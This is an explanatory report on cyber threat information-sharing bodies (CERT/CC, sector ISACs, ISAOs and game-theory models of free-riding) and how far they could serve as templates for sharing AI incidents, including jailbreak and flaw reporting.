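# Cyber threat information-sharing organizations as a template for sharing AI incidents

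## What security organizations share and why it is hard

In cyber threat information sharing, organizations exchange information that helps them recognize, prevent or recover from attacks on their computer systems. Companies and governments have built institutions to do this since 1988. The oldest are response teams, often called CERTs or CSIRTs, which receive reports of security incidents and coordinate the response. Starting in 1998, American industries set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), member organizations that each serve one sector, such as banking or electricity. Companies also run exchanges among themselves, individual specialists trade warnings in closed online groups, and government agencies send out their own feeds. Since 2018, researchers and officials have proposed these arrangements as models for sharing information about the misuse and failure of artificial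 intelligence (AI) systems. Some AI developers began sharing such information with each other in 2025.

Sharing threat information is useful because attackers reuse their methods. A group that has built a convincing fake login page will try it on many firms, and whichever firm spots it early can warn the rest. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, borrows the security executive Tony Sager's idea that one organization's detection becomes another's prevention. This also makes sharing hard, because the warning protects organizations other than the one that detected the attack.

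### Four kinds of information

For *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018) interviewed 16 practitioners and experts. They found that the security organizations they studied mainly share threat indicators, although attack methods, vulnerabilities and accounts of whole incidents would also be useful to others. A likely reason is that indicators reveal the least about the firm that shares them.

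A threat indicator is a piece of data that helps recognize an attack. It may be the internet address of a server the attacker controls, the subject line of a malicious email, or the fingerprint of a malicious file, a short string that software computes from the file's contents and that is the same for every identical copy. Security software can load indicators and act on them without anyone reading them. Indicators mostly describe the attacker, but Johnson and colleagues warn that network indicators in bulk can also reveal to outsiders how the sharer's network is structured and which security tools protect it. They advise firms to remove the addresses of their own machines before sharing.

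Specialists call attackers' methods TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures). These include which malicious program a group prefers, how it delivers the program, and the order in which it proceeds once inside a network. Methods stay useful longer than indicators because an attacker can replace an address in minutes, while changing a habit takes some effort. Sharing methods also reveals more about the firm that shares them. A description of how intruders moved through a firm's network lets readers infer how far they got and what the firm's monitoring could detect, and an attacker who learns this can adapt.

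A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit. How much a firm reveals by sharing one depends on where the flaw is. If it is in a product that thousands of companies use, the finder can tell the maker privately so that the maker can fix it before it is made public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. If it is in the firm's own systems and hasn't been fixed, anyone who learns of it could use it to break in.

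An incident account describes what happened to a firm, including how the attackers entered, what they took and which precautions failed. Such accounts are the most instructive information a firm can share, but they also reveal the most about it. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that the underlying records can contain exploited vulnerabilities, recent data breaches and the names of users who may have behaved improperly, so firms say little. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, an economic analysis from June 2015, reviewed recent breaches and found that outside experts, not the victims, had released most of the details. It cites the retailer Home Depot, which fell to an attack much like the one on Target, another retailer, even though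 the outline of the Target attack was already widely known. That outline may have been too thin to act on, or Home Depot may have known enough and not acted.

### Two banks and a phishing campaign

In a hypothetical case, one bank does the work of sharing and another benefits. At nine one morning, an employee of Bank A reports an odd email that appears to come from the bank's payroll provider. The security team searches the mail system and finds sixty copies from three addresses, each with a link to a page that imitates the bank's login screen. This is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or running malicious software. Two employees have already entered their passwords. The team resets both passwords, deletes the remaining copies and blocks the three addresses. An analyst then removes the recipients' names and anything that describes the bank's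 mail servers, checks with a lawyer and, at ten, posts the three addresses to an exchange that several dozen banks use. At eleven, Bank B's mail filter, which loads new entries automatically, starts rejecting the same emails before anyone there sees them.

Bank B and its customers gained. Bank B paid for its connection to the exchange and took a small risk of blocking real mail if one of the addresses was legitimate. Bank A bore the rest of the burden. It used an hour of an analyst's time and some of a lawyer's, and gave its competitors a hint that someone had targeted its staff. It got no extra protection that morning, since it had blocked the addresses before it posted them. Even banks that ignored the posting may have gained a little, if enough others blocked the emails to make the campaign not worth continuing.

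Bank A still has reasons to post. Bank B may spot something early next month and post it in turn. The benefit can also come sooner. If Bank A had posted a malicious attachment, a bank with a better laboratory might have analyzed it and sent back the findings, as in one of the scenarios that Johnson and colleagues describe. But these benefits depend on what others choose to do later, while the burden of posting is certain and immediate. Bank B can also read every posting and write few or none. Economists call this free-riding, and from 2003 they derived it formally. According to the Congressional Research Service, ISACs generally have no means of preventing it. Johnson and colleagues observe that many organizations only consume indicators and that the producers are often those with more advanced security capabilities, which suggests that some of the rest stay silent because they have nothing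 to offer.

### Why firms hold back

Bank A risked little by posting three addresses. It would have risked more by describing the two employees, their passwords and the hour or so in which an intruder could have used them. A firm deciding whether to share considers the possible harm to its reputation and competitive position, its legal exposure and the staff time required. Fees are a smaller concern. The Congressional Research Service estimated that sharing, including membership of a specialized organization, probably cost under $100,000 in total. Firms worried more that they might break privacy or antitrust law, give rivals a lesson they had learned at great expense, or frighten off customers and investors. A council of ISACs told congressional auditors in 2004 that the benefits of sharing are often hard to see, while its risks and costs are "direct and foreseeable".

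Some of these fears may be exaggerated. In the three months after Target's breach became public in December 2013, the company's share price rose by 19%, while Costco's rose by 9% and those of Walmart and Best Buy fell by 3% and 22%. This is weak evidence, because it covers one company over one quarter, and the analysis that reports these figures also cites academic studies that found the opposite effect. The figures also concern a public announcement, whereas Bank A would have been telling a closed group. The Congressional Research Service concluded that such fears, exaggerated or not, may be the main reason firms keep quiet.

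Competition also makes sharing harder. Firms that make similar products with similar technology have the most to learn from one another's incidents, but they are also the most likely to be rivals. Antivirus vendors got around this, according to Sedenberg and Dempsey, by agreeing to share virus signatures, the patterns their programs use to recognize malicious files, and to compete on ease of use and customer support instead. They could do this because a vendor that gave up its exclusive signatures still had something distinctive to sell.

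Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviews suggest that most of this sharing depends on trust between sharers and recipients. Sharers need to be confident that regulators and litigants will not use the information against them, that attackers will not obtain it, and that nobody will leak it to the press. Recipients need to be confident that the information is sound. In some groups, members also expect others to contribute roughly as much as they do. These conditions are easier to meet in small groups, so as a group grows, its members become less willing to share sensitive material.

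Many exchanges let members share anonymously, which lowers the risk to the sharer's reputation but makes the information less useful to everyone else. If Bank B does not know who posted the three addresses, it has less reason to believe the report. If the same addresses appear twice, it cannot tell whether two banks saw them independently or one bank posted them twice.

Recipients can have trouble using shared information even when the source is known and honest. The information has to arrive while the threat is live, concern systems the recipient runs, and contain enough context to act on. Too many irrelevant entries can overwhelm a small security team. Delay is a common complaint about government sources. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that representatives of one organization outside the federal government received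 an FBI briefing on a threat about five months after it was identified, long after a phishing crew would have stopped using Bank A's three addresses.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Bank A's action at ten o'clock was information sharing. Much of the argument about AI incidents confuses information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out to distinguish the three. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI developers, published the brief in May 2026.

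In information sharing, as the brief uses the term, participants continually exchange findings and warnings, usually by choice and before anything has gone wrong for the recipient. Incident reporting starts when an event meets a set definition. The affected firm then notifies a government body, usually because a law or an order requires it, and the information flows in one direction. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage, which the affected firm mostly does itself, under time pressure. Bank A was responding to an incident when it reset the passwords and deleted the emails. If an intruder had used one of those passwords to copy customer records, the bank might also have had to report the incident to its regulator. It could have done either without sharing anything with Bank B.

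A reporting duty that covers the wrong events can discourage voluntary sharing. If describing a problem to its peers obliges a firm to tell a regulator, its lawyers will advise it to describe fewer problems. The Forum therefore wants reporting duties to apply to precisely defined events, and near-misses and early warning signs to be shared voluntarily.

The Forum has an interest in separating mandatory reporting from voluntary sharing, since its funders are among the firms that would have to report, and it takes no part in mandatory reporting itself. An authority that hears only of events above a threshold may also learn of a danger late. But others have drawn a similar distinction independently of the Forum. Nelson and colleagues, writing about ordinary cybersecurity a year earlier, separate the formal notification of regulators and affected parties from the sharing of threat information,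 which they describe as usually voluntary. Before 2015, the security specialist Dan Geer had proposed a similar division for cyberattacks, with compulsory reports above a threshold of harm, as in disease control, and voluntary reports of near-misses, as in aviation.

### AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system was misused or failed and caused harm, or nearly did, though definitions differ on whether near misses count. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly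 have led to such harm an "AI hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects, so under both definitions the label is the same whether a criminal or a programming error caused the event.

This makes a large difference for sharing. Misuse looks familiar to a security team. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published accounts of people who used its models for phishing, writing malicious software and running covert influence campaigns. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven such reports between February 2024 and June 2025. The adversary in these cases may turn up next at another developer, which might recognize him by traces such as account details or characteristic requests. Sharing those traces would resemble the exchange between Bank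 A and Bank B.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarize patients' records, the system leaves out a drug allergy, and a doctor prescribes that drug. This is a failure rather than an attack, so there is no address to block. Other hospitals and developers would want to know how the system came to omit the allergy, under what conditions it would do so again, and whether other models share the defect. Answering them would mean both giving an account of an incident and disclosing a vulnerability, the two kinds of information that firms have been least willing to share in cybersecurity. The developer would also be describing a fault in a product it sells, whereas Bank A only had to admit that criminals had written to its staff.

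A jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, falls between these cases. It works somewhat like a vulnerability, and members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share such information. Whether they and other developers will keep sharing it, and how far sharing can extend beyond attack data, depends on whether banks' reasons for sharing traces of an attack also apply to AI companies.

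## CERT/CC and national response teams, from 1988

On November 2, 1988, the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a student named Robert Tappan Morris, began spreading across the Internet, which then mostly connected universities, laboratories and military sites. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the universities that were trying to stop it. Nobody had been given that job in advance. An informal network of users and administrators brought the worm under control, according to the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991).

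Scherlis then wrote to the head of DARPA to propose a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On November 14 Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department-funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Less than six weeks after the worm, DARPA (1988) announced a Computer Emergency Response Team with a coordination center at Druffel's institute. That center is now the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC.

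DARPA expected the center to maintain contacts among technical experts, site managers, companies and officials, and to connect them when something went wrong. It did not expect the center to solve every emergency itself, because there were too many kinds of computers and networks for any single organization to keep the necessary experts on staff. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the institute's magazine, explained that the hardest part of a computer emergency was often communication between the affected sites, not the technical problem.

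### One report, from receipt to publication

DARPA also wanted the center to help find and repair vulnerabilities, and this became a large part of its work. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in free image-reading code that dozens of manufacturers have copied into cameras, printers and hospital scanners. She doesn't know every manufacturer that uses it. Some may ignore her, and others may threaten to sue. If she tells only one and it releases a fix, attackers can study the fix and use what they learn to attack the other manufacturers' products.

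She can avoid much of this by going to an intermediary. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure with an intermediary's help as the de facto standard. When CERT/CC decides whether to step in, it considers whether a flaw affects several vendors, whether it could do nationwide or worldwide damage, whether a mediator would help, and whether the reporter wants to stay anonymous. The flaw in the image code affects several vendors, which would be enough for it to qualify.

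A researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC through an online form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and counted 13 required fields on CERT/CC's form, against four to nine on AI developers' forms. CERT/CC's staff then try to verify the report. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because they lack the time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If they accept the report, they try to contact the manufacturers privately, tell them about the flaw and say when CERT/CC plans to publish it.

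CERT/CC usually publishes a flaw after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts from the initial report, while its procedural guides count from the first attempt to contact the vendor, which gives vendors longer if verification is slow. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established technical standard, and vendors can negotiate the timing. It publishes a Vulnerability Note, which describes the flaw and credits the researcher unless she objects. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalog, so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

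CERT/CC (2000) introduced the 45-day rule in October 2000, which drew criticism at once. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Government Technology that the delay helped attackers, who didn't need 45 days. He conceded that the center could hardly please both those who wanted flaws published immediately and those who wanted to wait for a fix.

The deadline changes a firm's incentive to stay silent about information that could hurt it. Bank A, in the phishing example, could keep its information to itself, but a manufacturer cannot keep a flaw secret by staying silent once an outsider has found it. The manufacturer can only try to have a fix ready when the note appears, so it has a reason to cooperate even if it would rather nobody knew. This pressure applies only to flaws that outsiders can discover, so it does not make a firm describe a break-in that only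 its own staff have seen.

CERT/CC now runs its cases on a web platform called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. The center previously relied on encrypted email, which it found error-prone, especially at scale. On VINCE, the researcher, the manufacturers and the center's staff can discuss a flaw directly. Manufacturers need an account to see the reports that concern them. Researchers can submit a report without an account but need one to follow the case. CERT/CC tells users to expect a response within three days. The center no longer has to relay every message, but more people learn of a flaw before it is fixed.

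### National teams and FIRST

DARPA intended its team as a prototype for others. By 1991 several emergency response teams in the United States offered round-the-clock service, and governments and companies elsewhere later built their own. A national team typically serves as its country's point of contact. If a Brazilian bank finds that an attack comes from a server in Poland, the two national teams can put the right people in touch. In the European Union, where national rules on vulnerability disclosure had long been fragmented, the law now also gives public bodies a mandate to coordinate disclosure.

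The teams' global association is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1989. It holds conferences, trains staff and maintains common standards, but has no authority over how its members handle an incident. Its standards include the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that mark how widely recipients may share information. To join, a team needs a site visit and the sponsorship of two existing members, according to FIRST (2017). These requirements give members some basis for trusting a team they have never worked with.

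FIRST had 387 teams in 83 countries in 2017. SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reported that it had more than 820 teams in over 110 countries by January 2026. Members include national teams, such as Colombia's ColCERT, and corporate teams, such as those at Google, Airbus and Samsung. These figures show that the model spread, but they don't measure how much information the teams share with each other.

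CERT/CC is still prominent among them. One of its staff sits on FIRST's board, and its host institute organizes a yearly technical meeting for national teams. Montenegro's Cybersecurity Agency (2026) attended the 21st meeting in Denver, where the subjects included incident response in the age of AI.

### Neutrality and its strains

Every open case at CERT/CC describes a way to attack a product that its maker may not yet have fixed. Criminals and some governments would like that information. Researchers and manufacturers will hand it over only if they trust the center to use it for repairs. Manufacturers also need to trust that the center will not favor a competitor.

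The US government has been closely involved with the center from the start. DARPA presented the institute's ties to the Department of Defense as an advantage, and its planned network of contacts included "investigative agencies, where appropriate". It also announced that the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, would help lead efforts to create more teams. Today the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, sponsors VINCE. Public money does help neutrality in one way, because a center funded by fees from manufacturers would depend on the companies whose flaws it publishes.

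Some national teams are part of intelligence agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a FIRST member, belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, a signals intelligence agency. Such agencies can use unrepaired flaws to spy, so they have a reason to want some left open. This creates a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that either team has withheld a report.

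International politics can also disrupt cooperation between response teams. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended a response team run by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Kaspersky protested that the decision called into question the "fundamental principle of trust" among experts from different countries (Kaspersky ICS CERT, *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension*, 2022). FIRST has so many government bodies among its members that it could hardly have stayed out of the conflict.

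CERT/CC's most damaging dispute concerned Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. In 2014 Carnegie Mellon researchers withdrew a conference talk on defeating Tor's protections. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the network, later told Motherboard that the Software Engineering Institute had compromised Tor in early 2014 by operating relays. In November 2015 the Tor Project alleged that the FBI had paid the university at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called this allegation inaccurate, and Motherboard described it as unsubstantiated.

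The university replied on November 18, 2015, in a statement that Gizmodo printed in full. The statement complained of inaccurate media reports and said that one mission of the institute's CERT division was to find vulnerabilities so they could be fixed. It implied that the university had given up the research under a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, and had not been paid for complying. Threatpost's *Carnegie Mellon Says It Was Subpoenaed-And Not Paid-For Research On Breaking Tor* described the statement as vague about the ethics and legality of the attack. In February 2016, Motherboard reported that the Department of Defense had funded the research and that the FBI had subpoenaed it. The university said it had nothing to add to its statement.

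In *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that CERT/CC had lost its credibility as an "honest broker". By his account, the researchers submitted the flaw to CERT/CC, and neither they nor the center told the Tor Project. If that is right, the center failed at the basic task of a coordinator. The allegation of payment remains unproven, but the subpoena is troubling even without it. If a subpoena can obtain a research group's data, one could also obtain a coordinator's case files, whatever its staff have promised the people who report to them.

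### AI flaws since 2023

The Software Engineering Institute launched an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023, and it was fully operational by October. The team works with sponsors in the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and focuses on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use. The institute directed people who found AI flaws to CERT/CC's existing form instead of creating a separate public channel.

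Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, and Gregory Touhill, who directed the CERT division, described its first six months at a conference in 2024. They shared lessons but no count of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The first lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and occur throughout a system, not only in the model. One of their examples was faulty software for graphics processors (the chips that run AI models), which can leak sensitive data from memory. CERT/CC can treat this like the image code, because the flaw is in a specific piece of software that somebody can rewrite. McIlvenny nevertheless expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

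The center's experience with many vendors should also be useful. People who find a weakness in one AI model seldom check whether other companies' products share it, McIlvenny says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC can check across all of them and warn the companies that built the model into their own products. AI systems may even be easier to test than some household devices, since their interfaces are often more standardized.

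Other parts of the procedure fit AI less well. To reproduce a fault, a developer needs to know which model version the reporter used and whether she reached it through a website, an app or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Laboratory attacks may also fail in practice. *Securing AI*, an older analysis from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that published attacks on machine-learning systems tend to ignore obstacles such as changing light or noisy data.

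A coordinator also needs someone at the company who will take the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no disclosure channel at all. Acceptance was only 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), two of the problems most specific to AI.

CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline may be the hardest part of its procedure to apply to AI. CSET found that developers can often only partly fix machine-learning flaws. If a developer can only make a jailbreak less reliable, a note published on day 45 gives attackers a method that still works. Waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, which would remove the pressure on developers that makes the procedure effective with ordinary software.

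AI researchers have also been slow to use the center. Longpre and colleagues found that few of them knew of CERT/CC and similar coordinators, and that many people simply post jailbreaks on social media. To address this, their paper, which McIlvenny co-wrote, introduces a website, also called FLARE-AI, where a reporter can fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. VINCE has been one of the destinations since 2026, and staff from CERT/CC and the AI team review the reports that arrive there and contact the affected companies when they think it is warranted. The university's July 2026 announcement explains this process but reports no cases that have gone through it.

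FLARE-AI accepts every kind of AI flaw and incident, while CERT/CC's form covers only vulnerabilities. The hospital whose AI system left a drug allergy out of a patient's summary could therefore use FLARE-AI to report the error to the developer and an incident database. CERT/CC might well decline the case because it involved no attacker and perhaps no security flaw.

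## Sector information-sharing centers, from 1998

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) serves the members of one industry, which usually designs and runs it, whereas CERT/CC takes reports from anyone who finds a flaw. The idea comes from *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63), which President Bill Clinton signed on May 22, 1998.

The directive concerned critical infrastructure, meaning the systems the economy and government need to function at all, such as electricity, banking, telecommunications and water. Private companies own and operate many of these systems. In the earlier Executive Order 13010, Clinton had given this as a reason for government and industry to work together. He now wanted the country to be able, within five years, to protect its infrastructure from deliberate attack. He preferred companies to take part voluntarily, and reserved regulation for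 cases where the market had clearly failed to protect the public.

Each sector got a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banking and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. An official from that agency would consult the industry and identify a "sector coordinator" to represent it. The two would then assess the sector's weaknesses and draft a plan. Clinton also told his national coordinator for security to encourage companies to create an information sharing and analysis center, and the companies would decide what it did and how it dealt with the government. He suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a possible model. Such a center would employ technical experts with no power to regulate or prosecute. They would record the normal number of incidents, pass reports between companies and keep a library of past cases.

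The center had no police role, but its main government contact was to be the National Infrastructure Protection Center, which was part of the FBI. Companies' reports were therefore supposed to go through the center to a law enforcement agency. GAO observed in 2001 that businesses may avoid law enforcement because its procedures can be costly to follow and an incident can damage their image.

Clinton's directive described one center for the whole private sector, as Sedenberg and Dempsey point out, but industries built their own. There were 15 of these information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) by 2004 and more than 20 by 2017.

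### How an ISAC works

Suppose a water utility discovers that a stranger has logged in to the computer that controls its pumps. If it belongs to the water sector's ISAC, it can report this through a secure website. The center's staff, on duty day and night, work out what the intrusion could mean for other utilities and warn them by encrypted email. GAO described roughly this service in 2004, when it interviewed officials from all 15 centers. Centers also held conference calls, and some ran members-only libraries and discussion boards.

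The utility keeps some control over its report. Some centers told GAO that they pass a report to outsiders only if the member who sent it agrees. According to the Congressional Research Service, some centers, including those for defense manufacturers and for oil and gas, also let members share anonymously with each other and with the government. Centers verify who their members are. If staff know who sent two matching reports, they can withhold both names and still tell members that two different companies saw the attack.

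The analysts are supposed to add knowledge of the industry. A general warning about a software flaw is more useful to a railroad if someone has checked whether the flaw affects the systems railroads use. In 2004 the telecommunications center also had staff in the Department of Homeland Security's operations center, and an analyst from the rail industry's center worked there part-time. Secrecy limited what officials could tell other analysts, and seven of the 15 centers said they were still waiting for security clearances or needed more.

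### Money and staff

Because the directive left the design to industry, the centers had little in common as organizations. These six were among the 15 that GAO reviewed in 2004:

| Center | Who paid | Who did the daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | Federal government, with companies lending staff | Contracted analysts under a government manager |
| Information technology | Founding members, then annual dues of up to $40,000 | A contractor |
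| Electricity | The industry's reliability council | The council's own staff |
| Water | Annual dues of $750 to $7,500, plus federal money | A contractor |
| Food | Nobody | Volunteers from trade associations |
| State governments (MS-ISAC) | New York State | New York State |

The food industry's center closed because too little information was shared, according to the Congressional Research Service, even though more than 40 trade associations had belonged to it. Because members worried about privacy, the center had relied on the Department of Homeland Security for analysis rather than doing its own.

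Dues deter the small firms that most need help. The oil and gas center charged its members at first. In late 2002 the Department of Energy agreed to fund it so that smaller companies could join, and a free version opened in February 2003. Ten of the 15 centers told GAO that government funding was important.

Most centers said they covered a large part of their industry, but this coverage often came from a few big members. The public transit center reached just under 5% of transit agencies, but those agencies carried 60 to 70% of passengers. GAO did not check the centers' figures, which count organizations that could receive a warning and do not measure how many ever sent one.

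### What the centers held back

In April 2001 GAO reported that only the electricity industry had two-way information sharing with the FBI's center. By December 2000 the telecommunications ISAC had received warnings from the FBI's center but had sent it no incident reports. ISAC officials said members had seen nothing important enough to share. The members had also not agreed on what would count as important, because they used different monitoring software and had different thresholds for raising an alarm.

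FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, accepted government information but did not let any government body use FS-ISAC's own information. In May 2000, it learned of the email virus ILOVEYOU hours before the FBI's center did, but did not pass on a warning.

The electricity industry had two advantages. It had worked with the FBI before, and its reliability council spent much of 1999 negotiating with the FBI's center over which outages and threats utilities should report and how officials would handle the reports. In December 2000, information from utilities helped uncover a potentially damaging attack method, and the industry and the public were warned.

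GAO looked at five centers again in February 2003. Four estimated that they sent the FBI's center between one and four incident reports a month. FBI officials thought this might be about right, given the agreed thresholds. Officials at the oil and gas center said they had reported nothing, but the review also cites one of the center's officials as saying that the center and its members did send reports. Three of the five centers kept a library of past incidents that the government could not see.

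All five centers said they worried about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records held by federal agencies. A journalist, competitor or attacker might be able to obtain a company's description of a weakness once an agency had it. Two centers also said their members feared prosecution under antitrust law for cooperating with competitors.

These legal fears can't be the whole explanation, because the electricity center had the same concern about public records, yet it reported incidents and was the only one of the five to open its library to the government. Its experience suggests that a working relationship and an agreed definition of a reportable event can matter as much as legal protection. But this is only one industry, and its council had been coordinating utilities since 1968, long before it was called an ISAC. AI developers have no comparable history with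 a government agency.

The centers also complained about the information they received from the government. The information technology ISAC said the FBI center's alerts often repeated what ISACs had already reported. By GAO's 2004 review, the Department of Homeland Security had taken over most of the FBI center's work, and one ISAC said the department's information sometimes arrived after news reports and with less detail. Companies have less reason to share information when they get little useful information in return.

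### The 2002 law

Congress responded to the fear about public records with the Critical Infrastructure Information Act, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. If a company voluntarily gives the department qualifying information about critical infrastructure, the government may not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials may generally use it only to protect infrastructure. The law also limits use of the information in civil lawsuits and by state and local governments, and penalizes federal employees who disclose it improperly.

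In February 2004 the department opened a program to receive such information. Staff decide whether a submission qualifies for protection and then share it with authorized agencies. A company can describe a weakness in its network to the department with less risk that a stranger will later obtain the file by requesting it. The protection applies to what companies tell the government, so it did little for a bank that wanted to warn other banks. None of the provisions that GAO lists deals with antitrust.

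Companies also worried about liability. Nextgov's *Liability concerns chill industry participation* (March 2003) described firms asking who would be to blame if they reported a vulnerability in good faith, nobody acted on it and harm followed. Members of the telecommunications center worried that they might be liable for reporting a problem that involved another company. Congress addressed liability in the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act).

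One reading is that companies faced several real legal risks and Congress had removed only one. Another is that legal objections are easier to state in public than reluctance to help competitors or admit a failure. In 2004 the ISACs' own council gave some support to the second reading by saying that practical and business considerations were perhaps the greatest barriers. GAO said in 2003 that it was too early to judge the law's effect, and a year later it still could not say whether the protections would lead companies to share more.

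### Beyond sectors: ISAOs

Organizing by sector assumes that each company belongs to a single sector and that companies in the same sector face similar attacks. Large companies often don't fit into one sector. Target, the first retailer to join FS-ISAC, joined because it also owned a bank. Other companies had no center, and in 2004 the ISACs' council suggested a "General Business ISAC" to give them basic security information.

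President Barack Obama responded to this problem in February 2015 with Executive Order 13691, which encouraged companies to form information sharing and analysis organizations (ISAOs). An ISAO does much the same work as an ISAC, but its members can organize for any reason. Sedenberg and Dempsey found ISAOs for industries outside the traditional list, such as legal services and sports, and for regions, including Maryland and northeastern Ohio. Others formed around a shared problem.

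A new body, the ISAO Standards Organization, works with these groups on voluntary standards, guidelines and best practices. Such guidance could spare a new group from inventing its own membership rules and procedures, but the group would still need members who trust each other and money to pay analysts. Sedenberg and Dempsey give examples of people using the new category, but they considered the effectiveness of ISACs hard to assess and that of ISAOs even harder.

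The looser category suits AI better than sectors do. The developer of the hospital AI system that omitted a drug allergy is probably outside the health sector, and a bank or an insurer may be using the same model to summarize its own files. A warning shared only within a health ISAC would not reach the bank or insurer, and might not reach the developer. The AI-ISAC that the US government called for in July 2025 would therefore have to share warnings across sectors.

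### MS-ISAC and its funders

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments, which cannot easily pay for round-the-clock security staff. New York State started it in January 2003, funded it and ran it from the state's cybersecurity office. By 2004 it covered the District of Columbia and every state except Kansas. It held monthly calls, sent alerts and left most physical threats and natural disasters to other state agencies. By 2015 all 50 states and many local governments were members.

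So many members could join because others paid much of the cost. New York paid at first, and the center later came to depend on federal money, which it lost in 2025 even though its members still needed the service. An ISAC funded by dues has to persuade its members each year that it is worth the price, and it tends to lose the poorest. Grant funding lets an ISAC admit everyone, but a single decision in Washington can cut off its income.

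MS-ISAC has stayed open as a division of a nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security (2026). In September 2026, the center announced that it would test AI tools with OpenAI. State and local bodies in the pilot, including MS-ISAC members, will use OpenAI's technology to find and prioritize weaknesses in their systems and help fix them. The two organizations plan to publish what they learn. The pilot could help towns with very small security teams, but it also gives the center a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose AI failures its members may need to report.

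## Economic models of sharing and free-riding, from 2003

The ISACs relied on companies to volunteer information, and many volunteered little, partly because of legal fears. From 2003, economists asked whether companies would share even if they faced no legal risk. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. *Information Sharing in Cybersecurity*, a review of 82 papers, found that game-theoretic models dominate research on the subject. In the main models, firms left to themselves share too little, but the reason differs from model to model and determines which remedy could work.

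### Sharing as a saving on security

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, imagine two firms, each with one set of confidential data to protect. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and loses L₁ if someone breaches its data. Each firm also shares a fraction of its security knowledge, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. Firm 1 therefore receives knowledge worth θ₂x₂ from Firm 2, and it chooses its own spending to minimize

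P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

where P₁ is the probability of a breach. Its own spending and the knowledge it receives both lower that probability, with diminishing returns. The firm keeps spending until one more dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of received knowledge replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million without sharing, and each now shares half of what it knows. Each then spends $6.67 million, because half of the other's $6.67 million makes up the missing $3.33 million. Both are as secure as before, at two thirds of the cost.

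Suppose Firm 1 stops sharing while Firm 2 keeps sharing. Firm 2 receives nothing and goes back to spending $10 million. Firm 1 gets the benefit of half of that, so it needs to spend only $5 million itself, which is $1.67 million less than when both shared. Firm 2 can make the same calculation, and once both withhold, each spends $10 million again. Gordon and colleagues prove in general that if firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which no firm gains by changing only its own choice) is one in which neither shares anything.

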